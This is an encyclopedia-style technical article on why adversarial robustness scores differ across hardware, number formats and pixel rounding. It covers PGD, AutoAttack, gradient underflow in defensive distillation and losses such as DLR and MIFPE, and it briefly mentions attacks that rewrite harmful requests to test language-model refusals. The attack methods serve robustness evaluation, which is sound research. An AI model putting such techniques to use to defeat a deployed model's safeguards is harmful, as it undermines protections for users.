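# Reproducibility of adversarial robustness scores across hardware, numerical precision and quantisation

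## How robust accuracy is measured and where numerical differences enter

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving the right output when someone has altered its input to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model. For an image classifier, an attack program searches for a small change to each picture in a test set that makes the model mislabel it. The score is the share of pictures for which the program finds no such change. For a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, the attack rewrites the requests, and evaluators count how often the model still refuses.

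Robust accuracy is computed in finite-precision arithmetic, so the processor rounds after nearly every operation. The result depends on the number format, the order of the additions, the software library and even the number of images processed together. Two laboratories can therefore run the same attack on the same model and images and report different scores without either making a mistake. Whether the difference matters depends on what the score counts and where rounding enters the calculation.

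### What the score counts

The term "adversarial examples" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could change a network's prediction. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which an input x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x if the model gets x′ wrong and the distance between the two is at most ε, the perturbation budget. For images, the distance is usually the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images, the customary budget is 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

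*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right for every perturbation within the budget. Because nobody can try every perturbation, the published figure is the share that the classifier still gets right after an attack has searched for perturbations that cause errors. Below, "robust accuracy" means this measured figure, and "true robust accuracy" means the share under the original definition.

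Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack produces a wrong label or, with a language model, the forbidden answer. The denominator needs checking because papers differ on whether they count only inputs the model originally classified correctly. One RobustBench model classifies 89.48% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 62.82% after the attack. Its error rate under attack is 37.2% over all images, but the attack succeeded on 29.8% of the images the model had originally classified correctly.

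A classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the label is the class with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so the label is correct when the margin is positive. Numerical differences affect the score only if they change the sign of a margin or lead the attack to a different input.

### How the search works

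Most attacks on image classifiers descend from projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method. They treat the attack as a maximisation problem: among all inputs within the budget, find the one with the highest loss, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the correct class falls. The search goes like this:

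1. Start from a random point within the budget around the picture.
2. Run the network forward and compute the loss.
3. Run it backward to get the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
5. Project the result: bring any pixel value that has left the budget or the valid colour range back to the edge.
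6. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

The next point is P(x + α · sign(g)), where x is the current point, g is the gradient at x, α is the step size and P is the projection. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, repeats this update 100 times by default, with a step size of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

The sign function in this formula affects reproducibility because it discards the size of the gradient. Components of +10⁻⁹ and −10⁻⁹ therefore produce full steps in opposite directions. If two processors compute opposite signs for one near-zero component, the two searches' values for that pixel can differ by 4/255 after a single step of 2/255, which is half the budget.

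A fixed step size and a single loss function make PGD fail on some models. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove those choices, and RobustBench uses it as its standard evaluation. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD, a PGD variant that starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then resumes from the best point found so far. One version maximises cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences, targeting nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped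 changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image. In RobustBench, each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break, and an image counts as broken if any of the four breaks it.

Counting the worst case image by image can lower the measured robust accuracy. On a 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang, the four attacks run separately left robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, while the ensemble left 29.35%, because different attacks broke different images. Goodfellow (2018) had argued for this way of counting in *New CleverHans Feature*, because reporting only the best single attack understates the worst-case error.

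### Why the result is only an upper bound

If an attack finds an adversarial example for an image, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, either none exists or the search was too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Croce and colleagues note that computing the true value for ℓ∞ and similar budgets is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so researchers usually rely on the upper bound for large models. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists, but this bound is often far below the true value.

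The upper bound can be loose. Xiao and co-authors reported 52.4% robust accuracy for their model, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Some of these overestimates have a numerical cause, in which a gradient of the loss function rounds to zero and the attack stalls.

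An adversarial example lowers the bound on robust accuracy only for the network as computed in the environment where the example was misclassified. A second environment computes a slightly different function from the same weights, so although the example usually works there too, this needs to be checked.

### Number formats and the order of addition

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand, which holds the leading binary digits. A format with more significand bits can represent more closely spaced numbers. The distance between two neighbouring numbers is called a unit in the last place, and it doubles each time the numbers increase past a power of two. A single correctly rounded operation has an error of at most half a unit in the last place.

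| Format | Significand bits | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing between 8 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 24 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| TF32 | 11 | 0.00098 | 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 11 | 0.00098 | 0.0078 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0078 | 0.0625 |

The bit counts include the implicit leading 1. TF32 is an input format for matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA processors, which add up the products in FP32. TF32 and bfloat16 cover the same range of magnitudes as FP32, but the largest finite value in FP16 is 65,504.

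The right-hand column is the most relevant to logits, which may well lie in that range. In bfloat16, two logits near 10 that differ by 0.03 can round to the same number. The margin is then exactly zero, and the label depends on a tie-breaking rule such as "take the lower class index".

Rounding alone would not make results irreproducible, since every machine could round in the same way. The trouble starts because floating-point addition is not associative: the result depends on the order of the additions. FP32 represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly, but beyond that point the spacing is 2. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties sends it back to 2²⁴. Hence

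(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

The case is extreme, but floating-point sums commonly depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by Thinking Machines Lab, takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different answers. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, shuffled lists of random FP64 numbers before adding them. The sum moved by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 100 numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ with a million. FP32 is 2²⁹ times coarser than FP64, so the change with a million numbers would be something like 10⁻⁴.

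A difference in the last digits of two numbers can also grow when the program converts them to a shorter format. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.1628 in two different orders. Both FP32 sums are about 23.3828, which is halfway between two FP16 numbers, so one sum rounds to 23.390625 and the other to 23.375.

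A network computes each logit through successive matrix multiplications, each of which adds up hundreds or thousands of products. Four things commonly change the order in which those products are added.

In atomic additions, many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) add their partial results to one memory cell. The hardware guarantees that every addition takes place, but the order depends on which core finishes first and can change from one run to the next. Parallel code on a CPU can behave similarly. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran the same parallel sum ten times and got five different results, while a version with an enforced order always gave the same result.

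A kernel is the GPU program for one operation. Libraries contain several kernels for the same matrix multiplication and choose among them, often by the shape of the matrices. One kernel may add 100 terms in a row, while another may form five sums of 20 terms and then combine them.

Changing the batch size (the number of inputs the network processes together) changes the shape of the matrices, and therefore which kernel runs or how it splits its sums.

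GPUs from different generations vary in the number and size of their compute units, and libraries divide the work differently to suit each GPU. Srivastava and colleagues also cite differences in cache size and memory latency, which affect the order in which threads run.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

People who call an evaluation deterministic may mean one of three properties, and the weaker properties do not imply the stronger ones.

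Run-to-run determinism means that the same program on the same machine with the same batch gives identical bits each time. GPUs achieve it more often than their reputation suggests. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied two 2,048 × 2,048 bfloat16 matrices a thousand times and got the same bits every time. Atomic additions can make results vary between runs, but the forward pass of a language model typically contains none. The backward pass is less likely to be deterministic, because a widely used way of computing gradients through attention layers relies on atomic additions. This is a problem for robustness work because gradient-based attacks need the backward pass, unlike ordinary accuracy tests.

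Batch invariance means that an input's output does not depend on which or how many other inputs the network processes with it. A script in the same blog post multiplies one row of a matrix first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differ by as much as 1,669.25. This gap is a poor guide to the differences in real networks, because the entries run from −1,000 to 1,000 and large terms nearly cancel. The script gives the same two results every time on a given machine, so the multiplication is deterministic from run to run but not batch-invariant. Special kernels can restore batch invariance, but they run somewhat slower.

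The third property, bit-exactness across machines, is the hardest to achieve. Srivastava and colleagues trained networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, random seed and deterministic library settings, and the results still diverged. Those settings control the order of operations only within one GPU architecture. Training compounds small differences over many steps, so the divergence was larger than a single forward pass would show. An attack of 100 rounds is also iterative, so it may compound differences in the same way.

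### Replay and rerun

Numerical differences can enter a robustness score in four places. The first is the attack's search, which runs hundreds of forward and backward passes per image. The second is the saved input. An attack usually holds its image in FP32, and saving it to an ordinary image file rounds each value to one of 256 levels. The third is the forward pass that produces the final logits. The fourth is the scoring rule, which compares logits, breaks ties and decides whether an input has stayed within the budget. Rounding the budget to a short decimal can introduce more error than floating-point arithmetic does. *Auto-ART* writes its budget of 8/255 as 0.031, which is about 1% too small, a difference far larger than the spacing between FP32 values. Croce and Hein list models tested at 0.031 separately from those tested at 8/255.

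There are two ways to check a published score on another machine. A replay feeds the saved adversarial inputs to the model again, while a rerun repeats the whole evaluation, including the search for adversarial inputs.

In a replay, the margins of the saved inputs limit how far the score can move. Suppose that, for each input, the logits from the two environments differ by at most d for every class. The correct class's logit and the highest rival logit can each shift by at most d, so the margin between them changes by at most 2d. A prediction can switch between right and wrong only if its margin crosses zero, so only inputs with margins between −2d and 2d can affect the score. (A misclassified input may also switch to another wrong label, but this leaves the score unchanged.) The share of saved inputs in that range is therefore an upper bound on the change in the score. If d is 0.001 and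 30 of 10,000 saved inputs have margins within 0.002 of zero, the replayed score lies within 0.3 percentage points of the original.

The 2d limit on the change in a margin is conservative, because reaching it requires two logits to each move by d in opposite directions. A shift that raises all logits equally does not change any margin. However, d must hold for the adversarial inputs themselves, and a value measured on unaltered images may not.

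The attack determines how many saved inputs sit that close to zero. PGD drives the loss as high as it can and often ends well past the boundary. FAB stops at the smallest change that works, so its outputs lie on the boundary or just beyond it. Croce and Hein left FAB out when they tested classifiers with random components, because even a small variation in the classifier is likely to undo FAB's changes. Switching GPUs causes a much smaller variation, but it could have the same effect. This hardly matters for many models, because the attacks other than targeted Auto-PGD add little. On the top CIFAR-10 model in their 2020 comparison, robust accuracy was 59.54% under targeted Auto-PGD alone and 59.53% under the full ensemble, so all the other attacks together contributed one image out of 10,000. On the Wang and Zhang model above, they contributed more than 400.

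The result of a replay also depends on which inputs the evaluators saved. If they kept only the successful ones, a replay can undo successes but cannot reveal new ones, so the score cannot fall. If they saved the final input for every image, including failed attacks, the score can rise or fall.

The 2d argument does not apply to a rerun of the attack, because it compares two outputs for the *same* input and a rerun may end at a different one. A rounding difference can flip the sign of a gradient component or change the result of the comparison Auto-PGD uses to decide whether to halve its step, and from then on the two searches are at different points. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same picture and found that the endpoints lay about as far apart as randomly chosen points within the budget. The second search can therefore break an image that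 survived the first, however large the margin at the first search's final input. In AutoAttack, reruns can also diverge because an image broken one attack earlier drops out of the queue, which shifts the later images to other positions in their batches and may give them different random starting points.

The same experiment suggests that the total score should move much less than the individual searches do, because the loss values clustered tightly even though the endpoints were far apart. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four different random seeds on a CIFAR-10 model and obtained a robust accuracy of 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points, or between one and two images in 10,000. The standard deviations for three other models were between 0.000 and 0.018 points. Changing the seed disturbs the search far more than a last-digit rounding error does, so rounding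 alone should not normally produce a larger spread. This expectation applies only to models on which gradients guide the search properly. RobustBench is designed to exclude other models, namely those with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the forward pass.

### How large a difference has to be

A test set is a sample, so its sampling error gives a first yardstick for differences between scores. If a model's robust accuracy is p and the test set holds n independently drawn images, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50%, this is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images and 1.6 for 1,000. Fifty per cent is a realistic value. The ten CIFAR-10 models in *Auto-ART* run from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255, and *VanillaBench* (2026) gives 27% to 64% for its selection. The standard error changes little over these ranges. The seed-to-seed spread of 0.016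 points is about thirty times smaller than the standard error for 10,000 images.

The sampling standard error is useful for estimating how the model would do on other images of the same kind, but not for comparing two runs on the same images. Both runs share whatever luck went into drawing the test set, so it cancels in the difference, and only the images on which the runs disagree matter. Suppose the attack fails on 12 images in the first run but succeeds on them in the second, while the reverse happens for 4 others. The score drops by 8 images, or 0.08 points. If the runs had used two independent samples of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, and the drop would seem negligible. The paired calculation uses only the 16 images that changed and gives a standard error of about √16 = 4 images, or 0.04 points. The drop is twice that, which is suggestive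 but not conclusive; an exact test on 12 against 4 gives a p-value of about 0.08.

Even that test concerns images in general. If both runs are run-to-run deterministic, the eight-image difference on this test set will recur every time the two environments are compared. A difference of that size can matter. When RobustBench appeared, the best and second-best attacks on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues were 0.03 percentage points apart, or three images.

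The net difference can also understate how much two runs disagree. If 50 images change from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right, the scores are identical although the runs disagree on 100 images. This disagreement is visible only if the two counts are reported separately.

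## Attacks that fail because the loss rounds to zero

On some models, rounding inside the attack changes the robust accuracy by thousands of images in 10,000, whereas changing AutoAttack's random seed typically changes it by one or two. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured a robust accuracy of 79.67% with the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD, but 40.22% with all four AutoAttack attacks together. The classifier's logits were so large that the gradient of the loss rounded to zero, so Auto-PGD had no direction in which to change the image. This is called gradient masking, where the gradients stall or mislead an attack although adversarial inputs exist, which makes the score too high. A rounding step inside the model can have the same effect. Rerunning the attack does not expose the error, because the gradient rounds to zero every time.

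### The gradient of the cross-entropy loss

A classifier turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

To get the gradient, differentiate with respect to one logit z_k. The first term contributes −1 if k is the correct class and nothing otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is p_k. The derivative is therefore p_y − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. In vector form this is the softmax output minus the one-hot label, a list with 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the image x:

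∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes i.

The first term pushes the correct logit down, and the others push the wrong logits up. When the model is confident, p_y is close to 1 and all the coefficients are close to zero. Small coefficients would not hurt PGD in exact arithmetic, because it uses only the sign of the gradient, but in finite precision they can become exactly zero.

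### Where the terms vanish

Take two classes and a correctly classified image with margin Δ. Software normally subtracts the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials, so it computes

p_y = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ) and p_r = e^−Δ / (1 + e^−Δ),

where r is the wrong class. In FP32 the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. If e^−Δ is at most half that step, 2⁻²⁴, the sum 1 + e^−Δ rounds back to 1. Then p_y is exactly 1 and the correct-class term p_y − 1 is exactly 0. Taking logarithms, this happens once Δ reaches 24 × ln 2 = 24 × 0.6931 = 16.64. FP16 has 11 significand bits and bfloat16 has 8, so the same argument gives 11 × ln 2 = 7.62 and 8 × ln 2 = 5.55.

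At a margin of 16, the correct-class term should be −1.13 × 10⁻⁷, but FP32 arithmetic gives −1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which is 6% too large in magnitude. At a margin of 17, the term should be −4.1 × 10⁻⁸, but FP32 gives 0.

The wrong-class term stays nonzero at much larger margins, because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero than near 1. At a margin of 17, FP32 still stores p_r = 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ to about seven digits. The attack can still use the gradient to raise the wrong logit, but no longer to lower the correct one. The whole gradient becomes zero only when e^−Δ drops below the smallest positive number in the format.

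| Format | Correct-class term is zero from | Whole gradient is zero from about |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 36.7 | 744.4 |
| FP32 | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| FP16 | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 92.2 |

The value 16.6 appears twice because 2⁻²⁴ is both half the step above 1 in FP32 and the smallest positive number in FP16.

These thresholds depend slightly on the code and hardware. A program that computes the softmax in a wider format and rounds only the final probability gains one bit, which moves the left-hand limits to 17.3 for FP32, 8.3 for FP16 and 6.2 for bfloat16. On hardware that replaces the very smallest numbers with zero, the right-hand limit for FP32 is 87.3. A program that computed p_y − 1 as minus the sum of the other probabilities, which is mathematically equal, would not lose the term.

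The loss, −log p_y, also becomes exactly zero at the left-hand limit. If it is zero at every point the search visits, it never rises, so Auto-PGD keeps halving its step and returning to its starting point, even though part of the gradient is still usable.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence undermined by this effect is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They trained a network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. The probabilities this network assigned to the training images then served as labels for a second network of the same shape, trained at the same temperature. At test time, T was set back to 1. They reported that the attack's success rate fell from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network, and they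 attributed the drop to gradients that had shrunk by a factor of 10³⁰.

If the margin grows by 69, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, since e⁻⁶⁹ is about 10⁻³⁰. Adversarial examples can still exist when the gradient is this small, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that they did. Because training divided the logits by T, the distilled network learned to make them about T times larger. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. When T was set back to 1, the probabilities of the wrong classes usually rounded to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradient. This explanation fits the original results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

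For attacks that minimise the cross-entropy loss with a general-purpose optimiser, dividing the logits by T again was enough to restore the gradient. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks, which use the logits directly in their objective, found adversarial examples for 100% of the images on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. That figure counts a success however large the change to the image, so the size of the change is more informative. For a randomly chosen target class, distillation raised the average Euclidean distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This is fair when judged against the original claim, but the attack needed a change about 80% larger on CIFAR-10.

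Rounding does not explain every failure they found. One older attack already used the logits but failed because it gave as much weight to changes in very unlikely classes as to changes in plausible ones. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign, still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they say they cannot explain why. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Papernot and colleagues later extended the defence to deal with its numerical instabilities, and notes that the defence can be seen as gradient masking.

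### Networks without any defence

Conventionally trained networks can also have large margins. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identifies three reasons why gradient attacks on such networks fail on non-robust images. Only one involves precision, which is that the loss is zero or nearly zero and rounding makes the gradient inaccurate. On a small CIFAR-10 network, many of the images that survived FGSM had a loss below 10⁻⁸. The most effective remedy was to target the second most likely class, because the loss for that class is large when the model is confident in the correct one.

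They applied the remedy only to images that the ordinary attack had failed to break, and gave the randomised ordinary attacks extra random starts to keep the comparison fair. At a budget of 4/255, the remedy reduced the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation from 28.66% to 9.93% under FGSM, and from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD. On a larger network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, robust accuracy under FGSM fell from 19.78% to 3.36%. Single-step attacks are affected most because they use only one gradient. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduced the problem. On their simplest network, the remedy lowered robust accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 percentage points without weight decay and by 4.48 with it.

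The other two causes would remain even in exact arithmetic. Some network layers have kinks, so the gradient at the starting image can be wrong a short distance away. This usually changed the score by about one point, but by ten for FGSM on one network. Some training choices also slow the attack's search. One network's robust accuracy was 7.11% after five PGD steps and less than 0.1% after 100.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

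Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves every label unchanged, so it should not affect a robustness score, but it does change the cross-entropy. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on the classifier with the 79.67% score, from a 2019 defence by Atzmon and co-authors called neural level sets. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran PGD each time. With the original logits, almost every component of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate score.

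AutoAttack's answer is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The maximum is taken over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin. Multiplying every logit by a positive factor α doesn't change the loss, because α cancels. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either, because the constant drops out of both differences. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive if the image is misclassified. It doesn't saturate, because the formula contains no exponential. It requires at least three classes.

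For a target class t, the targeted version of AutoAttack's loss replaces the numerator with z_y − z_t and the denominator with z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. Across the models Croce and Hein tested, the attack using this loss was at most 12 points behind the best single attack on a model, while the cross-entropy version was up to 89 points behind.

DLR uses only a few of the logits, which can weaken the attack. On the neural level sets classifier, the untargeted version left robust accuracy at 44.50%, more than four points higher than the ensemble did.

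### Yu and Xu's account of rounding error

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, claim that floating-point error is a fundamental reason why gradient attacks overestimate robustness, including on models whose gradients do not vanish. They focus on the relative error of the gradient, which is the size of the error divided by the size of the exact gradient, and is 100% when the computed gradient is zero.

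Three CIFAR-10 defences had very different margins in FP32. Hypersphere embedding, which normalises a network's features and weights, had margins below 1. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training (training on images that an attack has altered), had margins up to about 10. Neural level sets had margins in the thousands. Only the last model's margins are large enough for the whole gradient to vanish, and it would still vanish in FP64, where the margin limit is 744.

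To study the other models, Yu and Xu took an adversarial input in a two-class problem and multiplied its logits by c = T/Δ, which changed the margin from Δ to T. They computed the gradient in FP16 for many values of T. The relative error was 100% for T above 16.64, reached its minimum near T = 1 and grew again as T approached zero. They conclude that rounding error grows as an image nears the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. As further evidence, they tracked images on which the cross-entropy attack had failed against the TRADES model. The margin dropped almost to zero within a few steps and then stayed just above it.

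Their remedy is a loss called MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors":

L_MIFPE(z, y) = CE(T · z/Δ, y), with T = 1.

CE is the cross-entropy loss and Δ is the gap between the two largest logits. The program treats Δ as a constant when it differentiates. Dividing the logits by Δ makes the gap always 1. With two classes, p_y is therefore 0.731 and the correct-class term is −0.269 at every step until the attack succeeds, whatever the scale of the logits.

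They tested 40 models on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, running PGD for 100 steps with each loss. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, for five of the CIFAR-10 models. "C&W" is the negative margin loss, which originated with Carlini and Wagner. The last column gives the lowest figure on RobustBench, from ensembles of at least 4,900 steps.

| Defence | CE | C&W | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
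|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| Uncovering limits (largest model) | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |

MIFPE beat cross-entropy on every model. It lowered the score by 39 points on neural level sets and by 0.86 to 7.58 points on the other 18 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ test. The attack is clearly effective, but it is less certain that it works for the stated reason.

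For neural level sets the numerical explanation is convincing, because the gradient underflows and every loss that avoids the underflow recovers about the right score. For the others, Yu and Xu's own control experiment is evidence against it. They ran ordinary PGD on the TRADES model in FP16, FP32 and FP64, and the robust accuracy hardly changed, which they take to mean that more precision is not a practical cure. FP64 is 2⁴² times finer than FP16, so if rounding were causing the overestimate, switching to it should have removed most of the error. The attack with a fixed T also followed a similar curve in all three formats, weakening at small T in each.

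The argument about the boundary also has a gap. Lowering T for a fixed image lowers c, which shrinks the whole gradient. But in an ordinary attack c stays at 1, and p_r rises to ½ as the margin falls to zero. The coefficients are then as large as they can be for a correctly classified image, and FP32 stores them to about seven significant digits.

A more likely explanation is that rescaling changes which classes the attack works on. Suppose the runner-up's logit is 0.1 below that of the correct class, and the third class's logit is 1.0 below. Cross-entropy gives the runner-up only e^0.9, or about 2.5, times the weight of the third class, so much of each step goes into raising logits that will not change the label. MIFPE multiplies the logits by 10, which raises the ratio to e^9, or about 8,100. Nearly the whole step then goes into closing the gap between the runner-up and the correct class,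 which would happen even in exact arithmetic.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replace the fixed T = 1 with a value recomputed at every step. They assume that the rounding error stays within a fixed bound (2⁻²³ in FP32) and choose the T that makes the gradient largest relative to that bound. With two classes, the best T before the attack succeeds is about 1.28, where T/(1 + e^T) is largest. At T = 1 the gradient is already 97% as large, which leaves little room for improvement. On their fifteen CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the new loss lowered robust accuracy by between 0 and 0.19 points compared with MIFPE, and on two ImageNet models it did slightly worse than MIFPE. Yu and colleagues call the gains modest.

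### Does the problem persist on adversarially trained models?

Cross-entropy attacks still overestimate the robustness of models trained to resist attack, but rarely because of underflow. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab et al., 2021) examined 19 such models on CIFAR-10. On four of them, cross-entropy PGD overestimated robust accuracy by more than seven points compared with stronger attacks. Only one of the four had logits large enough to cause precision trouble. Two had logits so close to zero that the model never gave any class a probability above 0.51. On one of these, by Jin and Rinard, rescaling the logits before the softmax cut the measured robust accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%. Very small logits do not cause underflow, so the overestimate came from the loss function rather than the number format.

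*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports more recent figures. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 70.28% with cross-entropy, 68.23% with DLR and 67.29% with the targeted DLR attack. The gap between cross-entropy and the targeted attack was about 3 points on CIFAR-10, 5 on CIFAR-100 and 6 on TinyImageNet, all at 8/255. The paper's own method starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. With an extra stabilising step, it reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network to 67.44% in 275 seconds, compared with 1,938 seconds for the targeted attack. The reverse order was consistently weaker. The success of starting with cross-entropy suggests that its gradients on these models are not mostly rounding noise.

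Zero gradients still occur in practice. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers that read paper ballots, found them at the softmax layer in PyTorch, in both 32-bit and TF32 arithmetic. An evaluator can quickly check for them by counting the zero components of the gradient, or by dividing the logits by a constant and seeing whether the robustness score falls.

### The same attack in 16-bit arithmetic

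Yu and Xu ran PGD in three formats, which is the most direct comparison available of one attack at different precisions. Their result is consistent with the thresholds. Margins on the TRADES model reach about 10, above the FP16 limit of 7.6, so some images do lose their correct-class term in FP16. The model is most confident on those images, and an attack is least likely to break them anyway. However, the comparison covers only one model and is reported only as curves, which could hide a difference of a few dozen images.

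*Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that attacks in mixed precision, where some operations use 16 bits, were weaker than full-precision attacks at every batch size. Programs often average the loss over the batch, which divides every gradient by the batch size. Summing the loss instead often made the mixed-precision attack stronger at larger batch sizes than a full-precision attack that used the average. Underflow is one possible explanation. With 128 images in a batch, averaging divides each coefficient by 2⁷, so in pure FP16 the whole gradient rounds to zero at a margin of 17 × ln 2 = 11.8 instead of 16.6.

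Other experiments generate the attack in one format and replay it in another. In *Defending with Errors* (2022), adversarial images made on a 32-bit CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack all fooled its bfloat16 counterpart. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) tested speech recognition in FP32, FP16 and bfloat16, with 100 adversarial recordings per attack type. The attacks succeeded almost completely when the model ran in the format used to create them, but weakened when the format changed. The results differ possibly because an image attack needs only one wrong label, while these speech attacks aim for a whole transcript and fail if a single word changes.

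No one seems to have published a full AutoAttack evaluation of the same model in both FP32 and a 16-bit format, with a count of the images on which the two results differ.

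## Adversarial images before and after rounding to 8-bit pixels

Saving an attack's output as an 8-bit image rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255. On the attack's scale from 0 to 1, a value might be 0.50342, which is 128.37 levels. The file stores 128, so the network later reads 0.50196. Rounding can move a value by up to half a level, or 0.00196, about 33,000 times the spacing of FP32 numbers between 0.5 and 1. An image that fooled the network in memory may therefore be classified correctly when the same machine reads it from the file, even if the network's arithmetic is bit-exact.

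### Rounding first and repairing afterwards

The attacks in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, which broke defensive distillation, search for an adversarial image with real-valued pixels and then round each value to the nearest 8-bit level. If rounding undoes the attack, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time, in whole levels, until the attack works again. Carlini and Wagner report that this search never failed, and their published success rates are for images after rounding.

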